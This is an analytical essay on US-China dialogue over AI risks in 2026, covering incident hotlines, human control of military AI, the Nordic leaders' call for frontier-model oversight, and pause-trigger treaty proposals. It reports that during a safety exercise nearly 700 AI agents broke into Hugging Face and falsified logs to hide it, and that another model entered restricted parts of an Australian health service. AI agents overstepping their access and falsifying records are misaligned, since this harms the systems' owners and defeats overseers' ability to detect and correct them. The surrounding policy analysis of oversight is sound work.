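Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the US-China dialogue on AI. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's Commerce Ministry said they had already held a first session in September. Both men can reach their presidents quickly, which is useful. But they also run the two countries' trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks on AI.

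On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to terrorists and other non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

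Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump publicly warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On 20 November Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same day Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not explain what these would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

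The military understanding goes further than the one Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, so both governments could claim to be keeping it while giving their machines very different amounts of autonomy. For example, an officer who approved 1,000 computer-selected targets in a day would take part in every decision but have less than 90 seconds for each.

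Neither government has let the talks affect its competition with the other. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said the military agreement would not change the contest for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

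The United States and China have achieved something like the 1963 hotline, but without the details that made the hotline usable. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be about as much as the relationship allows. He reasons that China is behind but still close enough to believe it can catch up.

### What an incident channel needs

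In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. In June, another OpenAI model had entered restricted parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

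Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network in the same way. The company would have to notice and tell the US government, which would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. An American official would then warn a Chinese one, who would need the authority to respond. As of 17 November, just before the Shenzhen summit, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after a warning.

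A warning could fail because the government that should send it may not know about the incident. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, compares the plan with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Those centres exchange messages day and night, mostly about things the two governments do themselves, such as carrying out arms control treaties. But private companies run the leading AI models, and some recent break-ins became known only because the companies chose to report them. Al-Sayed therefore thinks a channel is pointless without state regulation of AI companies. That is a little too strong, since a government could still pass on what its intelligence services learned, though it is hard to see how it could do so promptly and reliably.

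In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials did not answer American calls on an existing military line. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, says that no Chinese official wants to talk to the United States until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An automated cyberattack might leave only minutes to respond. The two governments could agree on a standard first reply that junior officers could send without permission, saying only that they had received the warning and were investigating.

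American and Chinese experts have proposed clearer rules, drawn from a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises their proposals. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would also protect energy, finance and healthcare systems, create a military hotline for AI incidents, and forbid AI to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two sides cannot use the same words for different practices.

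Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals, but they contain little that either would want to refuse. Compliance would be hard to check, because the victim of a cyberattack can't see whether a person ordered it. A government could order an attack and blame its AI. The rules would work better if they required the country where an attack originated to help stop it and repair the damage, whatever the cause.

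### The call for an international body

On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union. They want companies to test models before deployment and admit independent evaluators, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), the signatories also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

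The call does not create the institution or say what the thresholds would be, and it binds nobody. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. An inspectorate covering only the signatories would miss nearly all frontier training. The signatories do have some influence, because they include the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. Nothing in the call suggests that they plan to make access to those machines conditional on accepting inspections, but doing so would give them something closer to the Montreal Protocol's trade ban.

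Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI development, welcomed the call in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) but asked for practical solutions. China did not sign, although it says it wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" in any form.

The United Nations also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first thematic brief on the day of the call. The panel said the Hugging Face break-in had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). Scientific panels were very useful to the Montreal Protocol, whose members regularly tightened its limits after reading the panels' assessments. The AI panel has no such treaty limits to inform. It also needs information from the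 companies, but Secretary-General António Guterres could only encourage them to engage with the panel.

### Whether to seek a deal

Many people in Washington think seeking a serious deal with China would be a mistake. Trump argues that restraint would help China overtake the United States, and Bessent says that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. War on the Rocks raises the same problems of detection and secrecy as Vaynman and Volpe, and adds that governments are unlikely to give up military advantages that nobody can yet estimate. Rivals can also easily abandon lesser promises, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that a European agreement called for.

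These are good reasons to reject a large promise that nobody can check, but weaker reasons to reject an incident channel, which requires little trust from either side. They also don't show that racing is safe. An American lead might deter a Chinese attack, but it wouldn't help stop an American company from losing control of its own system.

Others want to stop the race altogether. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this cannot wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. A ban would address the worst danger directly, and the MIRI draft shows what an international version might look like. But an international ban would require the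 leaders of both governments to fear the technology, and Trump calls it "almost completely good". A ban in the United States alone would reduce the danger from American companies but leave Chinese ones free to continue.

In a September essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development and acknowledged that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China, but recommended keeping American restrictions on chip sales to the country. China's Foreign Ministry condemned "fearmongering", and the state newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

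The Chinese reaction is partly propaganda, but Amodei's proposal has the same weakness as Baruch's plan of 1946. Under both, a rival would have to slow down while the leader kept its advantage. The restrictions on chips would be more useful in negotiations if the United States offered to loosen them in stages as inspectors gained access to Chinese data centres. That would be risky, because China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed.

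Countries outside the two-power talks have a different complaint. *The Tribune*, an Indian newspaper, argues that a channel between Washington and Beijing might reduce misunderstandings but gives no one else a say, and that the two could end up writing rules for everybody. India did not sign the leaders' call and has no part in the channel. *The Tribune* wants India to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before the two powers do.

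Past treaties suggest starting with a few countries and admitting the rest soon afterwards. Three governments negotiated the nuclear test ban and then opened it to everyone, while a larger group wrote the Montreal Protocol and later paid poorer countries to comply. China's response to the test ban shows the danger of leaving out a country that can build the technology. For AI, the number of such countries could grow quickly as training becomes cheaper.

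### Starting small or waiting for a trigger

Since a large agreement is out of reach for now, many experts recommend small steps. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thinks the two presidents need only acknowledge that AI endangers both countries, which would make it politically easier for their officials to cooperate. Kelly and colleagues want regular talks to begin before the first crisis. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic short-term goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks.

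Confidence-building measures are voluntary arrangements that help rivals communicate and see what each other is doing, without limiting their weapons. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent accidents between their navies. War on the Rocks argues that these measures can also give early warning, because a state that suddenly departs from an agreed routine may be planning something. But it warns that negotiating them can become an end in itself.

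A bigger problem is that building trust through small steps is slow. The United States and the Soviet Union took 24 years to get from the hotline to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. If AI could become decisive within a decade, steps at that pace would not lead to a treaty in time, though they might still prevent an accidental war.

The alternative is to prepare a large agreement and wait until leaders want it. Forethought's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* proposes that the United States pause frontier AI development for one month once AI crosses defined capability thresholds. The US would use the month to convene other countries and draft treaties on the problems that very rapid progress would cause. The leaders' September call also mentions convening states at a threshold, but without a pause.

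A trigger of this kind lets governments that disagree about whether dangerous AI is coming agree now on what to do if it arrives, and those that think it won't arrive give up little. If the United States is seven months ahead, as Finke assumes, a one-month pause would also shorten its lead by at most a seventh, even if China kept working throughout.

One month is very little time to write treaties. The 1963 negotiations in Moscow took only ten days, but they followed nearly five years of talks. The conference that completed the United Nations Charter in 1945 took two months, even though the great powers had already given it a draft. Forethought itself thinks the convention might be feasible only if countries can agree quickly enough, and is unsure whether enforcement would work.

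Somebody would also have to decide that AI had crossed a threshold. If the American government decided alone, it could put off the announcement while its companies pulled further ahead, and a company could avoid triggering the pause by not running the relevant tests. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models would be more reliable. The plan also needs a rule for what happens if the month ends without a treaty. If development resumes, a country that opposes limits could avoid them by prolonging the talks for 30 days.

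### Preparing before leaders want a deal

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects AI mistakes to keep killing people until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider. Liao wants governments to work out beforehand how such errors could start or worsen a war. Otherwise they would have to do this during a crisis, while deciding whether they were under attack.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the United States and China first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two countries could then agree on a threshold for warning each other and assign technical staff to a channel for those warnings. China has some of the bureaucracy because its Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles AI. In the United States, responsibility is split among the White House, the State Department,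 the Pentagon and other agencies. A president would also need clear legal authority to order companies to pause AI development for a month.

A treaty with inspections takes longer to prepare than one without. Suppose each year brings a 20% chance of an AI disaster serious enough to make leaders want a treaty, and their interest lasts a year. Suppose also that engineers need three years to develop ways of monitoring chips. If they start now, there is a 51% chance that they will finish before the first such disaster. If they start only after the disaster, they will finish two years after leaders have lost interest.

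Waiting also makes the eventual treaty harder to verify, because untracked chips spread and training comes to need fewer chips. Governments could develop monitoring now, as Barnett advises, and also draft the treaty text, without agreeing on whether they will use either. If no disaster comes, this preparation will have cost a small fraction of what companies spend on AI each year.
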